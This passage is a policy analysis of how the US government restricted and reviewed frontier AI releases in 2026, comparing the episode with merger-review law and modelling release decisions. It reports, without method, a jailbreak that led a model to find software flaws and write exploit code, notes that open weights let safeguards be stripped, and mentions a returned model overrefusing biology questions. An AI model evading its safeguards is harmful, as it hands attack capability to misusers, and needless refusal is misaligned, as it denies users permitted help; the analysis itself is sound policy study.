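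Lutnick's order probably did not violate Executive Order 14409, although it imposed a license requirement ten days after the president had disclaimed one. The disclaimer covers only actions officials take under the executive order's section on frontier models, and Lutnick relied on a different law. That defense is narrow, and a developer reading the executive order on June 9 would not have expected the license requirement.

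No court had settled these questions when the essay appeared. Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the judge with little to decide.

### The stated reason and the suspicion of politics

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, but in conversation officials talked about the jailbreak. The two reasons are related, since weak safeguards would make Fable 5 more useful to a foreign spy agency. But a ban on foreign users is an odd way to deal with a jailbreak that an American criminal could use just as well, and it makes more sense as a quick way to get the whole model offline.

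Anthropic thought the jailbreak was too minor to justify the order. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Officials considered the jailbreak much more serious, and Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the "full cyber abilities" of the stronger model. If that were true, it is hard to see why much weaker models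 could reproduce the results.

Anthropic had published a summary of the British findings on launch day. Those findings sound at least as serious as Amazon's but did not lead to a shutdown, which suggests that the jailbreak was not the only reason for the order.

Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk, making it the first American company to receive that label. After the shutdown, officials complained to Axios at least as much about Anthropic's manner as about its model. One source thought the solution might be an "attitude fix" after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*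 quoted another source who objected to the company's "lack of seriousness".

There is also evidence that a real security concern predated the jailbreak. Weeks before the launch, the government learned that Anthropic had given a foreign telecommunications company access to an earlier Mythos model. Officials suspected the company of ties to China, and Anthropic cut off its access when asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and another official told Axios that no other company's model was as dangerous as Mythos. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that a model with these abilities and easily broken safeguards could justify government intervention.

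Most likely, the NSA was genuinely worried and bad relations made the response faster and blunter. If officials had trusted Anthropic, they might have asked it to fix the classifier over the weekend.

### Anthropic's case for a statutory power

Anthropic wrote in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would give officials more power than the executive order does. The company objected that it had received a secret letter without technical evidence and had no published standard to meet.

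Members of Congress from both parties raised related concerns when Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked about the bureau's preference for enforcement over rules. Kessler said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on "a phone call". He confirmed that the other departments that normally review export licenses had not formally reviewed this letter, and said the law did not require them to. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, which tests AI models.

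Merger law has most of what Anthropic wanted: a published filing threshold, a deadline for the first review, and a judge who hears both sides before the government can permanently stop a deal. But the FTC and the Justice Department took months to bring most of their cases, and a model that gave criminals a new weapon would need a faster response. A statute could allow a temporary shutdown and require the government to justify it to a court within days. The interim controls in the 2018 act let the government act quickly but did not provide for a prompt hearing.

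### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, and officials from Commerce, the Treasury, the NSA and the White House joined the technical talks. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA found its first changes inadequate and asked for more. The agency heads then approved the result one by one.

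On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, but Fable 5 remained restricted. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) puts the number of organizations at about 100. In his letter granting the permission, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the license requirements and to change the list at any time. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

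The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. Some users complained that the returned model also refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". This is consistent with the agency's rejection of the first fix, because a generally strong system can still fail against one particular method.

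The company also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed rating a jailbreak by how much new ability it provides, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find it. With such a scale, the two sides could at least have used the same criteria in their argument on June 12, and the jailbreak from Amazon's report would presumably have scored low on new ability.

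It is unclear which of these changes persuaded the government. Fox Business could not find out (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and Lutnick wrote only that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is surprising because the government had disclaimed any preclearance in its order four weeks earlier.

### Faster than any merger case

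The government stopped Fable 5 about a day after Jassy's call. The episode took 22 days from release to return, less than one merger waiting period.

| Case | From closing or release to the first order against the company | From that order to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Parker-Hannifin and CLARCOR | 7½ months, court order to preserve the filter business | 6½ months, sale of Facet |
| Illumina and Grail | 10 weeks, European order to keep Grail separate | 32 months, spin-off of Grail |
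| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 3 days, license requirement | 18 days, controls withdrawn |

To protect the filter business, the Justice Department had to file a suit and then ask a judge for an order, while the Commerce Department needed only Lutnick's signature for its order. Anthropic could also comply in an evening because its models ran on computers that it or its partners controlled, whereas a merged company has to find a buyer for a factory.

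The difference in speed also changes who suffers from delay. Chicago Bridge kept its competitor's business while it fought the FTC, but Anthropic had to take its best product offline on the first night, shortly after filing to go public. A lawsuit might have succeeded, but even a quick one could have lasted longer than the 18 days the company spent negotiating. The government could therefore get what it wanted without first showing that its order was legal.

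The next day, a person familiar with the matter called the letter a "de-facto licensing regime" in Axios. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process. By then OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had restricted the release of GPT-5.6 to customers the government approved one at a time.

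## GPT-5.6: a limited release while the government was still reviewing

On June 26, 2026, two weeks after Anthropic took its models offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved. Federal testers were still examining the model, and everyone else had to wait until July 9. OpenAI took a middle course between waiting for the review to end and releasing the model to the public at its own risk. Merging companies do not have this option, because they cannot partly close a deal.

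### A request before the launch

The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials had acted on Fable 5 only after the public had been using it for three days.

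OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees about the request on June 24. He wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", as quoted in Stan (2026), *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. He hoped to release the model widely a couple of weeks later. Also on June 24, he discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it, according to Axios' source. The source said officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

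OpenAI's own results partly support that description. GPT-5.6 comes in three models: Sol (the most capable), Terra, and Luna (the cheapest). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell short of the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety policy. Mythos 5 had built working attacks in most of its attempts on Anthropic's Firefox test, though the two companies' tests are not directly comparable.

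The limit applied to all three models, and OpenAI did not explain why Luna needed it.

### Why OpenAI agreed

In its public statement, OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It also wanted to work with the administration on the testing framework that Executive Order 14409 called for, so that later releases could follow a repeatable process. It objected to making this kind of government control over access "the long-term default", because such control kept the best tools from customers, including people who defend computer networks.

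In the same statement, OpenAI also attributed the phased release partly to uncertainty, because benchmarks cannot capture every way of using a model. But Altman's post on social media that day makes it hard to believe that caution was the main motive. He called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that it had come "instead of the open access launch we were planning on".

No law required OpenAI to wait. The executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, and the framework did not exist yet. But the Commerce Department had just shown that it could get a model taken offline in an evening. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner is certain that OpenAI noticed this, and he describes the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model.

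Conner has no direct evidence of what OpenAI's executives were thinking. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown. Both accounts could be right. OpenAI may have willingly shown officials the model from the start, but Altman's post shows that restricting the launch was a change of plan, and he told employees about it only after the shutdown.

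A rough calculation shows how much the threat would have had to weigh. The preview delayed the general release by 13 days, while Anthropic's models spent 18 days under export controls. Suppose OpenAI had ignored the request and released GPT-5.6 to everyone, with a chance *p* of a similar order. It would have lost 18 × *p* days on average, compared with 13 days for waiting, so releasing would have cost less time if

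18 × *p* < 13, or *p* < 72 percent.

OpenAI did not have those figures on June 26, however, when Fable 5 was still offline with no date for its return. If OpenAI had feared a 60-day shutdown, the threshold would have been about 22 percent. A company that had just turned down the White House could hardly assume its risk was lower than that. A shutdown also does damage that a delay does not, because customers lose a product they have begun to rely on. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had also threatened criminal penalties.

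7-Eleven could refuse the FTC a fifth extension in 2021 because the agency needed a majority of its commissioners and a judge's order to stop the deal from closing, whereas Lutnick had stopped Anthropic without a commission vote or a court order.

### Thirteen days of testing

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined GPT-5.6 during the preview. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, who stayed to answer questions. Meanwhile, OpenAI had outside experts keep trying to get around the safeguards and monitored whether the safeguards also blocked legitimate customers.

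On Tuesday, July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI approval to proceed (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI announced that night that it would release all three models on Thursday, and did.

Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. But he gave no details, according to *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review found a serious problem or how much safer the changes made the released model.

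The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is consistent with the executive order but not with how the participants behaved, since Lutnick had wanted the government's approval before the release and OpenAI said it had received a green light.

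The denial left OpenAI in much the same position as a company whose merger the FTC investigated and then let pass. OpenAI had waited and made changes, but it had no decision to rely on if officials later changed their minds. Commissioner Phillips had accused the FTC's leaders of keeping investigations open so that nobody could say they had approved a deal. The White House could avoid responsibility for GPT-5.6 in the same way.

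### Grok 4.5, released a day earlier

On July 8, the day before GPT-5.6 became generally available, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 to all its customers outside the European Union, with no preview period or list of approved customers. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed earlier in the year.

It is unclear whether the government reviewed Grok 4.5 before its release. Neither Axios' *Scoop: Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) nor Quartz (2026) mentions a review or a request to limit the launch, although both discuss the restrictions on GPT-5.6. But xAI, Google and Microsoft each had an agreement with CAISI on testing models before release, and these agreements became public in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI could have tested Grok 4.5 under xAI's agreement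 without anyone announcing it.

The government also had less reason to intervene. SpaceXAI conceded that Grok 4.5 did not match its rivals' largest and newest models. Musk called it "Opus-class", meaning comparable to Anthropic's Opus models. Opus 4.8 had done far worse than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's Firefox test.

That comparison does not show how dangerous Grok 4.5 was, because a model can match another at ordinary programming and still be better or worse at hacking. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on cyber capabilities with two benchmarks, but *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reported that the company launched the model without a card. If so, customers had the model before they could read the company's account of its risks.

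Musk's company may have received lenient treatment, or its model may have fallen below the level that worried officials. If there had been a published threshold, outsiders could have checked which explanation was right.

### The framework of August 2026

The administration finished its testing framework at the end of July, just before the deadline in the executive order. On August 4 it went through the framework in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. The White House decided not to publish the framework. Only participating companies can learn its details, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios,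 2026).

Most of what is public comes from people who described the meetings to reporters. They told Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and provides that nothing in it restricts them after release. This exception is large because a developer cannot take back an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

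During a review of up to 30 days before release, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the government would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, but it also means any delay comes when the company is ready to sell.

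The executive order classifies the hacking benchmarks and the threshold for coverage. Axios pointed out in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the order does not classify the framework itself. Merger law also keeps a great deal secret, but that secrecy protects the companies' filings, and the rules are public.

#### What the records requests produced

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

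The first response arrived within two weeks and was 132 pages long, almost all blacked out. The AI critic Gary Marcus learned little more from it than the names of two officials who had joined the discussion (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

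The government had to provide an index of the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes that index.

| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security, internal deliberations |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
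| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, confidential customer lists |

Protect Democracy had asked for records of the framework's legal authority, and the government pointed to the May draft. This suggests the government's search found no separate document explaining that authority. The order Trump signed nine days later says it does not create a licensing requirement, so the draft may not explain much either.

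The messages are more revealing because officials used them to name the partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest was sent the day before OpenAI's preview, which fits Altman's description of customer-by-customer approval. The White House could answer that its July denial concerned the general release, and that the executive order provides for the government and the developer to choose early users together. But for those two weeks, a customer's access to GPT-5.6 depended on the government's consent.

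#### Later releases

The government continued to get early access to models. Google said on July 21 that officials had been able to use its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before its release. The last withheld message is dated ten weeks after GPT-5.6 became generally available, so officials were probably clearing partners for newer models by then.

One of those may have been OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Semafor reported that Astra's release added to the pressure to publish the framework. But the summary of the index names no models, so it cannot show whether OpenAI released Astra before government testing ended, or whether any company did so with a later model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

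### If 30 days pass without a result

Nothing public explains what happens if the government has not finished its review after 30 days. The executive order limits the government's access to 30 days but attaches no consequence to the end of that period. The people who described the framework to Axios mentioned the 30 days and the security rules, but not what would happen afterward. The seven withheld pages may contain the answer.

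The White House's statement about GPT-5.6 implies that, if a release needs no permission, a developer may release its model on day 10 or day 31. Unlike the expiry of a merger waiting period, the end of the 30 days would not change the developer's legal position, because nothing prohibited the release before then. The developer would have to guess how officials would react.

The problem is likely to arise if companies submit several models at once. CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million and needs $84 million a year to carry out its duties under the president's AI plan, according to an Institute for Progress estimate in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. The FTC said it sent warning letters because it was short of staff. CAISI and its partners finished reviewing GPT-5.6 in 13 days, but OpenAI had previewed the model for officials beforehand and kept its own experts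 in Washington throughout.

### Arguments over the informal arrangement

The people who took part in the arrangement are its main defenders. Altman called it "a very productive process" and thought government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick". He expected the next release to go more smoothly. Axios' source on the June request said officials wanted to check the companies' safeguards because such models were so powerful. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, also thought the administration's efforts were right "given where things are". But he said the United States had passed none of the technology laws that other countries had, and "should never have been here".

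The results partly support them. OpenAI changed its models before the public got them, and its customers, unlike Anthropic's, didn't lose access to a product they were already using. The delay was shorter than a merger waiting period. Altman's praise deserves less weight, because his company needs the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

Critics' first objection is that the process amounts to licensing without a law. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune (2026) that the government was turning existing powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight" (quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

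Conner fears that officials could use this power for political ends. He writes that they could let one party's national committee use a new model before an election and not the other's, or secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. He gives no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders could not detect such favoritism while the list of partners stays confidential. The Center for American Progress often opposes the administration, but Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with disclosure and court review.

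More than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) lists Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, among the signatories. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country cannot have "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world".

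The government says disclosure could gravely damage national security. That is plausible for the hacking benchmarks, since a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. It is much less plausible for the length of a review or the effect of missing a deadline, since knowing those would not help a hacker. The government could publish those parts and withhold the rest.

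Secrecy may also favor large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the rules are mostly large, and that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Being left out harms those developers less because the framework exempts open models. A small company with a powerful closed model is worse off, since it cannot read the terms of the review until it has joined.

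## What an unfinished review would mean for a frontier AI release

A law that gives officials a fixed time to review an AI model must also specify what happens if they do not finish. Executive Order 14409, which invites developers into a voluntary review of up to 30 days, does not. The question does not arise under Europe's AI Act or the state laws in California and New York, because none of them makes a developer wait for officials before a release. It would arise under three proposals in Congress, each of which would let the government block a model.

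### Three rules for a missed deadline

A law could treat a missed review deadline as approval, which lawyers call deemed approval. The EU does this with mergers when the European Commission misses its deadline. The rule gives officials a strong reason to finish on time, and the company can rely on the approval even though nobody has made a decision.

A law could also let the developer release the model without treating it as approved. American merger law works this way. When the waiting period expires, the ban on closing ends, but the government can still sue.

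Or the ban could last until officials decide. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something similar for AI in September 2025. Their bill would keep an advanced system out of interstate and foreign commerce until it met safety criteria under a testing program run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

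On day 31, a developer could release its model under either deemed approval or the American merger rule. If something later goes wrong, a developer with a deemed approval can argue that the government has accepted the model and needs a new reason to act against it. The American rule prevents that argument, because under the HSR Act an agency's failure to act does not bar a later case.

The executive order comes closest to the American rule, although it never prohibits a release in the first place.

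The effect of a missed deadline also depends on what officials could have done with a finished review. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan's 2026 commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that CAISI could not block a release and that developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. Under this plan, a late review would leave the government with less information but would not change its power to stop a release, since it would have none. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI's position had softened since 2023, when it openly advocated licensing powerful models.

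### Laws that do not make developers wait

The EU AI Act does not require approval before a company puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The company must document the model. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks. The Commission, which also enforces the standstill on mergers, can evaluate a model, but the company does not have to wait for the result before releasing it.

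The European Commission has strong powers over a model after its release. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can also require a provider to withdraw or recall a model. The fine applies to breaches of the Act, and releasing a model during an evaluation is not in itself a breach.

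California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on publication. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes both, along with a similar Illinois law, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California gives the developer 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

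Neither state reviews the model before release, so there is no review deadline. A developer could comply with both laws and release a model before federal testers had finished with it. Its report would normally cover risk assessments and the involvement of outsiders, so it might show that testers had taken part without making clear that they had not finished. Anthropic did disclose in its system card that the British tests of Fable 5 were unfinished.

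California has little power to demand more than formal compliance with SB 53. Charlie Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that a company can comply by publishing documents that meet the law's formal requirements but contain almost nothing useful. He gives xAI's brief safety framework as an example.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by prohibiting the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone had reviewed it. Under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, whether a merger is illegal similarly depends on its likely harm, not on an agency's decision.

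### Proposals that would let the government block a model

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals as they stood on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how they treat an unfinished review.

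The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced on December 3 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, comes closest to a continuing ban. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so they presumably could not release one while its review was open. Hashim and colleagues do not mention a deadline for approval, a rule for when the deadline is missed, or a penalty for releasing a model without approval.

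The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that looked unacceptably dangerous.

That description leaves it unclear whether a developer could release a model while the evaluators were still testing it. If the ban covered only models that failed the standards, a confident developer might release its model early and pay a penalty if it turned out to be wrong, much as a company does when it closes a merger at risk. If the ban lasted until the evaluators finished, the developer would have to wait. The second reading fits better with Maloy's remark in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy,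 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies should show they have "done their homework before those systems go into wide use".

The same announcement includes plans for civil penalties, in unspecified amounts, and for emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency power would begin almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. During those 18 months, a developer could release a model without approval, and the government could order the developer to stop. This is roughly the American merger rule with a much faster remedy.

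Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer could therefore probably release a model while an evaluation was still open, unless the government had blocked the release. The bill began in July 2026 as a bipartisan measure. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026).

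Under Section 8 of the July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which meant at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order lasted 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew an order only after making a new finding. The developer got a quick hearing at which the government had to prove its case. The penalty for violating an order was up to $10 million a day. These terms may have changed in the revised bill.

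The July version would also have taken powers away, because it made Section 8 the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Shakeel Hashim (2026) wrote that a draft Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers arguably made a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. In June, Anthropic had publicly proposed letting the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

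| Law or proposal | Release while a review is open? | What the regulator can do afterward | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, no approval needed | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Yes, the state does not review models | Enforce publication and reporting duties | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, the state does not review models | Enforce publication and reporting duties | $3 million for a repeat violation |
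| FRONTIER Act, revised | Probably, unless the government blocks it | Block a dangerous model | $10 million a day in the July version |
| MONITOR Act | Presumably not, approval comes first | Block a dangerous model | No figure reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Unclear, probably not once the standards apply | Block a release or order an emergency halt | Civil penalties, no figure reported |

### Withdrawing a hosted model and recalling open weights

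A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because users never have a copy of it.

Some lawmakers want to guarantee that a developer can shut down its model. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored a bipartisan bill in July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to do so in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

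That would not work for a model whose weights the developer has published. The developer can delete its download page, ask other websites to remove their copies and offer a corrected version, but people who already have the old version can keep using it, change it and pass it on. A recall order under the EU AI Act would bind the provider but would not erase the copies on other people's computers.

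Publishing the weights also removes much of the protection that safeguards provide. Someone running a model on their own computers can leave out classifiers like Fable 5's and retrain the model to stop refusing. The theft of a hosted model's weights would have the same effect, which is one reason the state laws require developers to report such thefts.

Open weights have some advantages. Outside researchers can study the model, and defenders can run it on private networks without sending confidential code to another company. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so fewer people can run one than can use a chatbot. But criminals can rent hardware too, and none of this makes the release easier to reverse.

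Some harm remains even after a developer withdraws a hosted model. A user who asked it to find flaws in a company's software still knows those flaws. Attack code stays on the user's computer, and a competitor that has collected thousands of answers can still train another model on them. The useful work also remains, including any repairs defenders made to flaws they found with the model.

### A hypothetical release on day 31

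Suppose a law gives the government 30 days to test a new model. Day 30 passes without a result, and the developer wants to release the model the next day. On day 45, testers who have kept working find that a simple trick makes the model plan and carry out attacks on the control systems of water utilities. (The case is hypothetical, and so are the dollar amounts below.)

If the ban continues, the testers find the trick before the public has the model. The developer fixes it and loses at least two weeks of sales. It would have lost two weeks even if the model had been harmless.

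If AI releases followed the American merger rule, the developer could release on day 31 and the government could still act on day 45. How quickly it could act would depend on its other powers. If officials had to persuade a judge first, people could misuse the model for days or weeks. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order, but only if the attacks threatened at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A trick that helped criminals steal from small businesses might not reach that level.

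Under deemed approval, the developer may also release on day 31, but on day 45 it can point out that the law treats its model as approved. The government would then need an explicit power to revoke the approval or suspend the model. A legislature that chose deemed approval for AI models without adding such a power would be making a serious mistake.

If the developer hosts the model, it can switch the model off on the evening of day 45, after the public has had it for about two weeks. If the developer has published the weights, the danger lasts until the water utilities have fixed their systems, which could take years.

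The form of release also affects how much of the loss the developer bears. Suppose waiting from day 31 to day 45 would cost the developer $30 million, whichever form it chose. If testers find the danger after a hosted release, the developer loses $100 million in refunds, lost customers and emergency work, and attacks cost other people $200 million. If they find it after an open release, the developer loses only $20 million, because it has no service to shut down, but attacks cost other people $5 billion.

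Let *p* be the chance on day 30 that the model has a serious danger which two more weeks of testing would reveal. A developer that ignores harm to others will release the hosted model when

*p* × $100 million < $30 million, or *p* < 30 percent.

If it counted the harm to others as well, its possible loss would be $300 million and the threshold would fall to 10 percent.

| | Hosted model | Open weights |
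|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | $30 million | $30 million |
| Developer's own loss if the danger is real | $100 million | $20 million |
| Harm to other people | $200 million | $5 billion |
| Developer releases, counting only its own loss, if *p* is below | 30% | Any level |
| Developer releases, counting all the harm, if *p* is below | 10% | 0.6% |

With open weights, a developer that counted only its own losses would release the model even if it were certain of the danger, because it would lose more by waiting than from the discovery. If it counted everyone's losses, it should wait unless the chance of danger is below about 1 in 170. The calculation omits what users gain from having the model two weeks earlier. Including that gain would raise both thresholds in the last row, but the gap between the two forms of release would remain large unless the gain were enormous.

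In the merger example, a harmful deal could hurt customers, but a buyer that closed at risk also stood to lose its own $320 million, so it had good reason to estimate the danger carefully. A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't have a similar stake in the product, because it has already given it away.

The developer could reduce the risk by releasing the model in stages. It could give a small group access on day 31, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, open the hosted model to everyone some weeks later, and publish the weights after that. In the hypothetical, the testers would then make their discovery on day 45, while the developer could still withdraw the model. A staged release costs a developer much less than waiting, unless its business depends on publishing the weights early.

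### Whether a warning letter would change the decision

Suppose the government sends the developer a letter on day 29. Like the FTC's form letter, it warns that the review is still open and that any release is at the developer's own risk.

An AI developer would learn less from the letter than a merging company did. Companies often could not find out whether the FTC was still investigating them, so the letter gave them new information. A developer whose engineers are helping the testers already knows that the testing is unfinished. If the developer thought on day 28 that the chance of a serious danger was 5 percent, a standard letter sent to everyone in its position would give it no reason to change that estimate. Five percent is below the hosted model's threshold of 30 percent, so a developer that counted only its own losses would still release the model.

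A letter with specific findings could change the developer's decision. If the testers wrote that they had twice got past the safeguards and needed ten more days to learn how far the method went, the developer might raise its estimate to 40 percent and wait. It would also have a date to plan around, which the FTC's letters never included. Such a letter takes more work to write, but the testers would already have the findings.

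The letter's threat would be more credible than the FTC's, because the Commerce Department has already got a model taken offline in an evening. A developer might therefore obey even a vague letter for fear of an order, whatever it thought of the model. The standard letter would then work as an unofficial ban, with no finding for the developer to dispute.

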